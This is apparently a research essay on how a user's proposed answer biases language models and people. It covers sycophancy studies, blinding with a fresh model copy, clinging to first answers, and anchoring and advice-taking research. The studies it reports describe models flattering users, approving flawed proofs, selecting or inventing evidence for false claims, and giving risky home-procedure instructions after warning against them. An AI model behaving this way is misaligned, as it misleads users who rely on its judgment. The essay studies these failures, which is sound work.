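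These lists were good, and every version included the correct diagnosis more often after reading them, by an average of 20.4 points. On the evidence view, that is a success. But a doctor who reads the reply as an independent analysis will take the overlap as confirmation, even though much of it comes from the doctor's own list.

The researchers also supplied lists that omitted the correct diagnosis. These lists lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on average, but reasoning reduced the loss for some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings. Qwen3 lost 11.7 points without reasoning and 3.9 with it. More reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing at its high setting. So some reasoning models lose fairly little accuracy when given a misleading list, though the list still affects their reasoning.

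Lopez and colleagues added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to not being confident, and tested it on three models. It removed the loss in two of them and nearly all of the loss in the third. The models still benefited from the expert lists, so the sentence seems to have changed how they used the clinician's opinion without making them independent of it.

Indirect evidence suggests that a clean reasoning trace does not guarantee independence. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) asked nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the models had probably learned the outcomes. If the instruction had worked, they would have forecast these events no better than ones that came after their training, but it closed only 48% of the gap. The three reasoning models, including GPT-5.1,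 had larger remaining gaps than the other six, although 98.8% of their traces contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, so anyone judging their independence by their traces would have been wrong. Knowledge absorbed in training may be harder to set aside than one sentence in a prompt, so the 48% figure is weak evidence of how well a model could ignore "I think it's B".

### What happens when the model consults a blinded copy

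*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of instructions with blinding. It tests the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

In their first experiment, Christian and Mazor used 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" was always the favourable answer. Each decision had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. They measured the log odds of "yes" against "no" and calculated how far each answer was from the blinded one. A distance of 1.34 would move the probability of "yes" from 50% to 79%, and 3.85 would move it from 50% to 98%.

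| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from the blinded answer | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full case, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy of the case in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

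Every intervention in the table made the answers less like the blinded ones. The three instructions reduced the models' preferences between groups but didn't remove them. They also changed how often the models said "yes" overall, which could outweigh the improvement. The direct request to imagine not knowing the person's race and gender did worst.

The redacted copy is the closest equivalent to telling a model to forget that the user said B. In these conversations, the user asked the model to rewrite the case without race or gender, and the experimenters supplied a correct rewrite as the model's response. The user then asked the model to decide the rewritten case as if the original had never appeared. Race and gender no longer had a detectable effect on the decisions, but the decisions were still far from the ones the models gave when the original was absent.

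Finally, Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The fresh copy can't be influenced by anything left out of the prompt. On their own, the models used the tool poorly. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they hardly ever called it. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in these calls, but a third of its calls under the "ignore" instruction revealed the person's gender through pronouns. Sometimes a model sent the case but left out the question.

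The experimenters therefore supplied correct redactions themselves and observed how the models used the blinded answer. Both models usually adopted it. Their decisions were closer to the blinded ones than with any other method, and showed no significant bias for or against any group.

The second experiment tested for sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about washing up, each with a full account from both sides. In the prompt, they labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side", and asked the model which party it would side with. They then swapped the labels without changing the accounts. On average, labelling an account as the user's own moved the log odds in its favour by 16.1 in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. The smaller shift is enough to raise the chance that the model sides with a party from 1% to 99%.

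Instructions had little effect on Qwen, where the shift stayed above 11. They reduced the shift in GPT-4.1, but telling that model not to be sycophantic overcorrected it, producing a shift of 5.9 against the user. As in the sequence puzzle, a model that turns against the user is still influenced by who the user is.

For the blinded copy, the experimenters replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". Both models again mostly adopted the copy's verdict, and the remaining sycophancy was much smaller, though still significant. The models overrode their blinded copies more often when the verdict went against the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, and Qwen followed 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The figures show that the user's identity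 affected the final step, but the original labels could have biased the model's second judgment unintentionally, as they had biased its first. In either case, anyone can detect an override by comparing the copy's verdict with the final reply, a check that a reasoning trace doesn't offer.

The disputes were set up so that the user's identity carried no information, which made the blinded verdict the right one to adopt. A proposed answer such as the student's B usually does carry some information, so the model can be justified in overriding its blinded copy. Blinding provides *p*₀ but doesn't determine how far the model should move from it.

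Both models in these experiments had to answer in a single word, so they had no chance to correct the bias by reasoning. Some results from Lopez and colleagues suggest that instructions may work better on reasoning models. The blinded answer itself doesn't need to be tested on reasoning models, but it remains to be shown how well they use it.

### Whether a model clings to its first answer

Answering first might only replace one bias with another, because a model that has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the user is right. The main evidence for this objection comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, in which Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered, along with that model's accuracy,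 which ranged from 50% to 100%, and let it choose again. The prompt for the second choice sometimes showed Gemma's first answer and sometimes showed "xx" in its place.

Across all conditions, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With contrary advice, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 percentage points although it had received no new information. The researchers found the same tendency in GPT-4o and in o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

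They also found a bias in the other direction. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule justified, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. After contrary advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low if that answer was hidden and 9 points too high if it was visible. So on these questions, keeping the first answer visible left the model closer to the justified confidence, because its attachment to the answer offset much of its overreaction to the advice. The two errors may not offset each other so well elsewhere, but the result does mean that the 13.1% alone can't settle the objection, since many of the changes of mind in the hidden condition were capitulation.

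The model's attachment to a first answer seems to depend on whose answer it is. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible first answer came from a different model, it changed that answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a similar effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence.

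This suggests a way to combine the two opinions that should limit clinging. A program first gets the model's independent answer from a call that omits the user's answer. It then opens a new conversation with the question and both answers, presented as coming from two sources, along with whatever is known about each source's reliability. The new input contains no earlier commitment by the model to either answer. None of these studies tested the whole procedure, and it would still leave the model's overreaction to contrary opinions.

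Clinging to a first answer may be a more serious problem for reasoning models. In another part of their study, Lopez and colleagues let each model choose a diagnosis and then had a simulated clinician argue for a different one. When GPT-5 started out wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, it switched 86.4% of the time without reasoning but only 26.3% with the most reasoning. When it started out right and the clinician was wrong, it kept its answer 54.3% of the time without reasoning and 93.8% with the most reasoning. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the clinician is right when the two disagree. If a model tends to conform, the researchers advise clinicians to get its list of diagnoses before entering their own. If it tends to stick to its own answer, they advise using it for a second opinion but not expecting it to be a good partner in discussion.

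That advice also shows why clinging is less damaging when the reply reports the independent answer separately. If the user does the combining, it doesn't matter much that the model would have been reluctant to change its mind. The user has A, the reasons for A, and whatever led them to B. (People have their own difficulties with an opinion they read first, and the order in which a doctor and an AI speak can bias the doctor too.)

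### What blinding costs

Blinding takes at least one extra call to the model, which costs money and makes the user wait. If a reasoning model spends minutes on a hard problem, working it once without B and then considering B could take nearly twice as long. The extra call is wasted on the ball problem, because a current model will get 3/10 either way. A developer might use blinding only when the model is unsure, but seeing B in the ordinary conversation may already have changed the model's confidence. It is safer to decide based on the stakes, and safer still to use blinding when the user asks for a second opinion. Training a model to give the same answer with and without the user's proposal would avoid the extra call, if it worked.

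Redaction is the harder problem, because the program has to delete the user's opinion and keep any facts that come with it. "I think it's B" is easy to cut from the student's message. But if the student wrote "I think it's B, because our teacher said the first ball goes back in", cutting the whole sentence would remove a fact that changes the right answer. The blinded copy would then confidently answer 3/10, which is correct only if the first ball is not put back. If the student wrote "I multiplied 3/5 by 3/5", the working would reveal the proposed answer even after the letter B was removed. And when a pharmacist writes that a guideline supports B, the same words report evidence and express the pharmacist's reading of it.

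A model making these cuts can easily miss a clue, as the pronouns in GPT-4.1's calls show. A person who knows that the model will answer first can keep the clues out more reliably by asking the question alone and mentioning B in a second message. Most people won't think to do this, but an interface could have a separate box for the user's own answer.

Hiding the user's answer is not enough when the request is about that answer. If the student asks, "Where did I go wrong in getting 9/25?", a copy of the model that can't see the 9/25 can work out that the correct answer is 3/10, but the model can't explain the mistake without reading the student's answer.

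## The view that a proposed answer shows what the user is asking for

The third view holds that a proposed answer, as in "Where did I go wrong in getting 9/25?", often shows which task the user wants done before it gives any evidence about what is true. A user who says "I think it's B" may want their working marked, reassurance about a choice, or B taken as given, and each of these needs a different reply.

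### What different requests call for

Suppose a student asks a model to check a proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even number: "Call them 2*k* + 1 and 2*k* + 1. Their sum is 4*k* + 2, which is even." The conclusion is true, so a model that checks only whether the claim is true will find nothing to correct. But the student has used the same letter for both numbers, and so has proved the claim only for an odd number added to itself. A good reply identifies that step, explains why it fails and shows how much of the proof is still valid. The student can fix the proof by calling the second number 2*m* + 1, which makes the sum 2(*k* + *m* + 1).

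A correct number can hide a wrong method in the same way. On the ball problem, a student might write, "There are ten possible pairs and three red balls, so the chance is 3/10." The numerator should be the number of red pairs, which also happens to be three. With four red balls and two blue ones, the student's method would give 4/15, but the right answer is 6/15. A model that solves the original problem, gets 3/10 and sees that the student also got 3/10 may well approve the solution.

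Reasoning models often make this mistake. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) collected maths solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning, such as shuffled steps, a missing step or a circular argument. They asked nine models to grade the solutions from 0 to 3 and counted any grade below 3 as noticing the flaw. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the problems, but the best grader, Claude Fable 5, noticed the flaw in only 83.4% of the solutions, and GPT-5 in 51.6%. One solution cited a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that a collection contained 20 trucks, then showed that 20 fitted the question without ever deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that the solution didn't contain.

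When the final answer was wrong too, all nine models withheld full marks at least 97.4% of the time. The correct answer seems to have misled them. In four open models, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the model had approved and replaced its internal representation of the correct answer with that of a wrong one. This overturned 52% to 86% of the verdicts, although the steps were the same. People did better than most of the models, noticing 74.5% of flaws on a set of easier problems. But they were close to chance at spotting missing steps, and graders can reasonably disagree about how many steps a solution may skip.

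This is a problem for the view that the model should work independently first. Models in the study often did so, then relied on their own answer instead of reading the student's steps. An independent answer is still useful for checking a solution, but the model also has to read the solution line by line.

A user who writes "find the fault in my reasoning" has already decided that there is a fault. They need to know which step is the first that doesn't follow, and which later steps are wrong only because of it. If the reasoning is sound, the model should tell them so rather than offer a quibble to satisfy the request.

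A doctor who writes "I think it's pneumonia, help me test that" wants to know what to look for next, and even an accurate list of the model's own diagnoses may not help with that. The most useful test is one whose result would differ between pneumonia and its main alternatives. A test that is positive in 90% of patients with the suspected disease and 80% of patients with the likeliest alternative separates the two poorly. If another test is positive in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, a positive result multiplies the odds of the suspected disease over the alternative by six. A good reply also tells the doctor which results should make them abandon the diagnosis. Otherwise it helps them support the diagnosis rather than test it, and in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, examples that fitted people's guesses rarely led them to the rule.

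Some users have already made a decision and want it confirmed. If someone has accepted a job and asks whether they chose well, a new ranking of all their options won't help much, partly because the model doesn't know how much they care about pay, travel or colleagues. The model can help by assessing their reasons, warning them of any serious risk they have missed, and explaining what they can still change. The reply can be kind and brief, but it shouldn't endorse the choice if the model has good reason to think it was a mistake.

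Finally, a user may ask the model to act on an assumption. If the student writes, "Assume the first ball goes back. What is the chance of two reds?", the correct answer is 9/25, not 3/10. The reply only needs to state that assumption with the result. But the model should question a doubtful assumption that the user believes and plans to rely on. If someone asks for a building schedule "since we don't need a permit" but probably does need one, the model should say so before writing the schedule.

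### How the user's wording can mislead

A model that infers the task from the user's wording can get it wrong. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), Cheng, Sieh and colleagues asked language models to describe what a user was thinking and wanted. For messages about personal conflicts and advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of the models' responses. For trivia questions, some of which included a proposed answer, "seeking confirmation" was among the most common, at 15%. But the people the researchers surveyed expected more objective and informative replies from an AI than from another person asked the same question. A model that treats "I think it's B" as a friend's request for support will therefore often disappoint the user.

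The models were from 2024 and 2025. The descriptions of users that a model writes on request may not reflect what drives its ordinary replies. But Cheng and colleagues could make replies more or less sycophantic by adjusting internal representations linked to these descriptions, so the descriptions and replies are probably connected.

A proposed answer can also narrow the task too far. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied about 11,000 real conversations in which people asked chatbots about health. They counted leading questions about treatment, such as "Will drug X work for my condition?" rather than "What would be the best drug for my condition?" Leading questions made up about 23% of messages asking about treatment and appeared in about 33% of conversations containing such messages. A model can truthfully answer that drug X sometimes works without mentioning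 that another drug is the usual choice.

Many of these questions were harmless because the treatment was suitable. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them. One judged 26 to be about inappropriate treatments and the other judged 28 to be, but they agreed on only 18, or 24%. At least one of them objected to 36, so the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to a half. Paruchuri and colleagues studied what users wrote and did not measure how often models went along with it. They describe one case in which a parent wanted to perform a procedure on their child at home. The model correctly replied that only professionals should do it, then gave the parent instructions anyway.

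In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims, some true and some false, into requests that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article, with citations, supporting the claim. Averaged over all forms of request, the reasoning models failed to dispute 26% to 42% of false claims. When the user demanded an article, they failed to dispute 37% to 70%. The models were from 2025 and several were small, so newer ones may do better.

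Requests for one-sided articles explain part of this increase. People sometimes want one for a debate or a class, and writing it isn't the same as endorsing it. But the researchers also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported false claims, along with the reasoning traces. In 43% of them, the models had selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always in response to a request for an article. A request for one side of an argument might justify selecting evidence, if the reply makes the selection clear, but not inventing it.

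Even a plain instruction to solve a problem implies that the problem has a solution. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests how models respond when it doesn't. It introduces two benchmarks. In one, models grade mathematical solutions that include images, and in the other, they try to solve automatically generated problems whose conditions contradict each other. In one such problem, Ben might have four apples and Ana twice as many, with 15 between them. A good reply would point out that 4 and 8 make 12. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36.03% of the contradictory problems, going along with the task instead of questioning it. The rate rose to 70.24% after the researchers excluded problems on which the model wasn't competent enough for the result to be meaningful.

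### How wording alone changes agreement

In these examples, the task usually changed along with the wording. Other researchers kept the content as constant as they could and changed only the user's phrasing. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that..."), with affirmative and negative versions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two models scored the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

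Replies to questions scored close to zero on the sycophancy scale, while replies to the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also rose from statements to beliefs to convictions, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". The gap between questions and the other forms is partly built into the measure, because a user who only asks a question has given the model no opinion to agree with or flatter. The rise from statements to convictions is better evidence that wording matters, since the user takes a side in all three.

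Dubois and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This worked best when one model did the rewriting and another saw only the question. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a web summary of the study, recommends that users ask "Is X true?" instead of stating that they believe X. This is good advice for someone who wants to know whether X is true, but rewriting can also remove what the user wanted help with. If "I've decided to stop seeing my friend" becomes "Should people stop seeing their friends?", an impartial reply will be of little use to the user. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that automatic rewriting could change the user's meaning. They also used only questions without a clear right answer, so their results don't show how often a user's conviction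 makes a model state something false.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested much smaller changes in wording on 106 models. The prompts were about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow and which of two jobs to take. The models could answer only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each pair so that a model's preference for one option would cancel out. The table shows how often, on average, the models answered yes.

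| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

"Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of the 106 models. The other two forms gave almost the same result, in 102 of 103 models and 103 of 106. Part of the difference could come from the wording, because "maybe?" can be read as asking whether Luna might be better, and a model could say yes to that about both names. This ambiguity is less of a problem with "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which asks much the same thing as the neutral question. The gap there was smaller, but still 20.6 points.

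This seems to contradict Dubois and colleagues, who found more sycophancy when users sounded surer, but the two studies differed in what they measured and how they varied certainty. Dubois and colleagues scored whole paragraphs for flattery and deference as well as agreement, whereas Parikh counted only the word "yes". Agreement also rose in Parikh's study when the user stated a preference outright, as in the study by Dubois and colleagues.

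### Why resisting "right?" is not enough

Newer models in Parikh's study were often less likely to agree when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. In the first form of the question, the effect of adding "right?" on agreement went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Five of the six model families with enough releases to compare moved in this direction, though the size of the measured change depends on which neutral question is used as the baseline. A natural explanation is that developers have trained their models to be cautious when users seem to be seeking agreement.

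Parikh then tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as "right?" does, but it raised agreement by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (the name is a coincidence) agreed 28 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the name.

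A model could have a good reason to move toward or away from the user's proposed answer. When someone is naming their own cat, their liking for Luna is a reason to choose it, so the model might agree more. Or it might discount the preference to give an impartial opinion. But suggesting Luna with "right?" and saying "I've settled on Luna" reveal the same preference, so either policy should affect the model's answers to both in the same way. The models that resisted "right?" agreed more when told "I've settled on Luna", which is hard to explain as a considered policy on leading questions.

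Other variations also suggest that the models were responding to the construction. "Correct?" affected each model much as "right?" did (a correlation of 0.89), while the effects of "right?" and "I've settled on" were only weakly related (0.29). To test whether models were just reluctant to reopen a closed decision, Parikh changed the wording to "I'm leaning toward Luna". Of the 17 models in this test that resisted "right?", 15 still agreed with the tentative wording at least as often as with the neutral question.

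The third view is a possible defence of the models. A user who adds "Right?" is asking the model to vouch for a claim, which arguably calls for a higher standard than giving an opinion, so a model might reasonably say yes less often. But this can't explain the rise after "I've settled on Luna", because the user then asks whether Luna is the better choice, just as in the neutral version. Because the models had to answer yes or no, a "no" could also be a refusal to rank two names. And as Parikh acknowledges, the experiment can't show whether the models learned to react to a phrase or made a judgment that happens to coincide with it. Either way, a user who writes "maybe?" or "I've settled on it" has little protection in practice.

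### What the wording may change

These results suggest a limit on the third view. The user's wording may decide which task the model does and how it organises the reply, but it shouldn't change what the model says is true. A student who wants their work marked should get a line-by-line reply, and one who is in a hurry can have a single letter, but neither should be told that 9/25 is correct. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec makes a similar allowance for style. Context can override some of its defaults, which it calls guidelines, without an explicit instruction. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, but the model should still get its arithmetic right.

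A model can apply the limit by considering how it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) taught models to do this in their chain of thought, which brought sycophancy close to zero in the six models tested without making them ignore real evidence. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

The limit is harder to apply when the wording is informative. Suppose a student pastes in a long proof under the textbook heading "Find the error in this proof", and the model checks every step and finds nothing wrong. Assume that it catches 80% of real errors and never flags a correct step. If the student had written the proof and wanted it checked, and half of such proofs contained errors, the chance of an error would now be about 17%. But perhaps 98% of textbook proofs under that heading contain an error, in which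 case the chance is still about 91%. The heading should therefore make the model more confident that there is an error, even though its check of the proof gave the same result.

The user's tone can also be evidence. If people who write "I'm sure it's B" are right more often than people who write "maybe B", the model should give the confident answers more weight on a factual question.

So the principle needs an exception that lets wording change what the model says is true when the change is a warranted update. Bhalla and Gligorić's question therefore needs some care, because the model ought to have reached a different conclusion if the heading had been "Explain why this proof works". In Parikh's cat example, by contrast, "right?" and "correct?" give the model no information that "I've settled on Luna" doesn't.

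The textbook heading also doesn't show where the error is. The model should tell the student that it found no error, that the heading still makes one likely, and which steps it is least sure about. It shouldn't call a sound step the error just because the exercise requires one.

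## What studies of people show about seeing an answer first

The oldest studies of how people respond to seeing an answer first concern anchoring, in which an initial value pulls later judgments toward it even when it carries no information. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

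The two numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so a number unrelated to the question shifted the median answer by more than a third of the 55-point gap.

An anchor can also come from someone's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Both were far below the right answer, 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated too little from the result.

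In a third experiment, the value in the question affected people's confidence. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, choosing each so that they thought the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on one side of it. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds, giving a median answer of 3 to 1. The first group was too confident, since outcomes they gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was somewhat too cautious, giving an average chance of 34% to outcomes that happened 26% of the time.

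### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Someone who starts at 65% works down, and someone who starts at 10% works up. Each stops at the first plausible figure they reach, so the person who started at 65% ends with a higher estimate.

The other explanation is selective recall. To decide whether 65% is too high, a person considers whether it could be right. This brings supporting facts to mind, such as the many African countries they can name, and those facts are still fresh when the person makes their own estimate. They pay less attention to facts that point the other way, such as the number of countries in Europe, Asia and the Americas.

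If this is how anchoring works, considering the opposite should reduce it. A person who lists reasons why the anchor might be wrong will recall some of the facts that the first comparison left out. Chapman and Johnson (1999) argued that treating anchoring as the activation of supporting information provides a way to reduce it. In practice, considering the opposite has been among the more reliable remedies, though few remedies for anchoring work well. Bhalla and Gligorić use a similar method with models, having a model consider how it would have answered the opposite suggestion. But a person who lists only objections may become too sceptical of a correct suggestion, so they also need to weigh the reasons in its favour.

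Neither explanation has held up well. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. They did not find this in any of their four studies, which had 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km more for rivers with high anchors than for equally long rivers with low ones. A two-minute limit roughly halved the time people took but did not significantly increase this difference. That study alone was a weak test, because people with the time limit reported feeling barely more hurried than the others. The other three studies used different tasks and time limits, which makes the overall result more convincing.

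Röseler and colleagues also consider the selective-recall account falsified, citing other researchers' failed replications. They still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation. So psychologists can produce anchoring easily but don't know what causes it. Considering the opposite reduces anchoring, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because thinking of objections might also make people adjust further.

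### How large the effect is

The size of the effect is better established than its cause. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If the answers in two groups follow bell curves that far apart, a random member of the higher group gives a larger answer than a random member of the lower group about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But it varied greatly between studies, and little of the variation was due to chance.

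The wheel of fortune experiment is not typical. Schley and Weingarten found that effects were smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured a different kind of quantity, or when people saw it without comparing it to anything. Some experiments that used an obviously random procedure, such as rolling a die, found no anchoring. The older experiments may have found it because people suspected that the number was a hint. Effects were also smaller in studies with attempts to correct the bias or with incentives, and the incentive result qualifies Tversky and Kahneman's finding about payment.

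The strength of anchoring also depends on the kind of question. When laboratories repeated the classic experiments on factual questions in 36 samples, they found larger effects than the original study had. Replications on how much people would pay for products have been inconsistent, and the average effect is smaller than early studies suggested. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, in which anchoring increased with the size of the quantity people were judging, such as the number of dots in a picture. Larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, so an anchor has a wider range of plausible answers to influence. By the same logic, a suggestion should affect someone's judgment of a rare drug interaction more than their answer to a sum they can work out.

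A user's proposed answer is usually more informative than the anchors in these experiments. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of someone who is deciding what to offer for a four-bedroom house and starts from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. That price is a sensible starting point, and ending up near it is not necessarily a mistake. So to demonstrate bias when the number is informative, an experimenter has to show that people moved too far towards it.

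### How researchers measure the use of advice

Research on advice comes closer to the case of a user who says "I think it's B". Most of it uses what psychologists call a judge-advisor system, which Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, describes. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The adviser is often just a number on a screen from an earlier participant. For numerical questions, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

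weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If you think a project will take 10 weeks, a colleague says 20, and you settle on 13, you have moved 3 of a possible 10 weeks toward your colleague's advice, so its weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it.

Across 129 sets of data with about 17,000 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The best weight for an equally accurate adviser is one half, so people generally give advice less weight than they should. They gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they had reason to think were good, but they gave about the same weight to advisers they had reason to think were poor (0.32) as to those they knew nothing about (0.37). Treffenstädt suggests that people favour their own estimates either because they know the reasons behind their own answer but not the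 adviser's, or because they believe their own judgment is better.

The measure makes people appear more receptive to advice than they are, because researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero. It also requires an estimate made before the advice, so it can't be used for someone who saw the advice first. In that case, researchers need a separate group who answer without advice, the equivalent of a neutral condition.

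### Guessing before or after the advice

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) used five studies to compare receiving advice before making a guess with receiving it afterwards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them. In one, 605 people guessed the ages of people in photographs and could earn a small bonus for coming within three years. Half received the advice before they saw the photograph. The others guessed first, then saw the advice and could revise their guess. Participants believed the advice came from another participant, but it was the median guess of a separate group, so it was generally good.

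The people who saw this good advice first were less confident in it and tended to settle on a slightly higher or lower age than it suggested, which Rader and colleagues call pushing away. People who guessed first became more confident in the advice and gave a final answer near it if it was close to their own guess, but tended to ignore it if it was far from their guess.

In a study of 1,232 people, researchers varied the quality of the advice. Some participants received an estimate that was far too low or too high, such as 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. Those who saw such advice first stayed too close to it, which made their guesses less accurate. People who saw good advice first adjusted away from it, so they were less accurate than people who saw the same advice after making their own guess. The group that guessed first was more accurate overall, but people who received advice in either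 order did better than people who received none.

People stayed too close to bad advice and moved too far from good advice. Treating the advice as a starting point and then adjusting would produce both results. Someone guessing a 40-year-old's age who starts at 20 will adjust in the right direction but stop too soon, while almost any adjustment from 41 will make the guess worse. Consistent with this, Rader and colleagues found that people who saw the advice first judged it less favourably and searched for more clues. They also found that people moved away from the anchor in the same way in ordinary anchoring tasks when it was a good estimate.

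Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) found in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* that guessing first has its own drawback. They had 67 students estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group estimated each food, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. The other group saw six other people's estimates for each food but knew the food only by a letter, such as "D" or "K", so they could not form their own opinion.

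| | Average error in calories |
|---|---|
| First estimates of students who knew the food | 91.2 |
| Their final estimates, after five pieces of advice | 76.2 |
| Estimates of students who didn't know the food | 66.0 |
| A simple average of the six estimates on the screen | about 55 |

The students who knew the food left their first estimate unchanged 52.5% of the time. They had six opinions to draw on, including their own, but ended up about as accurate as the average of any two opinions. They were also more confident than the students who didn't know the food, even though those students did better. In a second study, the researchers didn't ask for a first estimate, and the gap was almost the same (76.0 against 66.1). People who know the question seem to form an opinion and favour it whether or not anyone asks them to state it.

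This is evidence against sticking to a first answer, but it doesn't support repeating the user's. The students who didn't know the food did well because they had six independent estimates to combine. With only one, they could have done little more than copy it. The simple average of all six estimates, which in the first group included the student's own, was more accurate than either group's answers. So the first estimate was useful, but the students gave it too much weight.

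### Advice that people know to be useless

People can be swayed by advice even when they have been told it is useless, although they usually give advice too little weight. For *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ran four experiments in which they told participants that the advice was useless. Participants should have given it no weight, but they still moved their estimates towards it. The effect remained when the researchers accounted for the possibility that some participants may have used the advice on purpose. They attribute it to anchoring, and found that the size of this involuntary effect did not depend on how good the advice was.

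People therefore tend to give good advice too little weight and worthless advice too much. An instruction to trust advice less would correct the second error but worsen the first.

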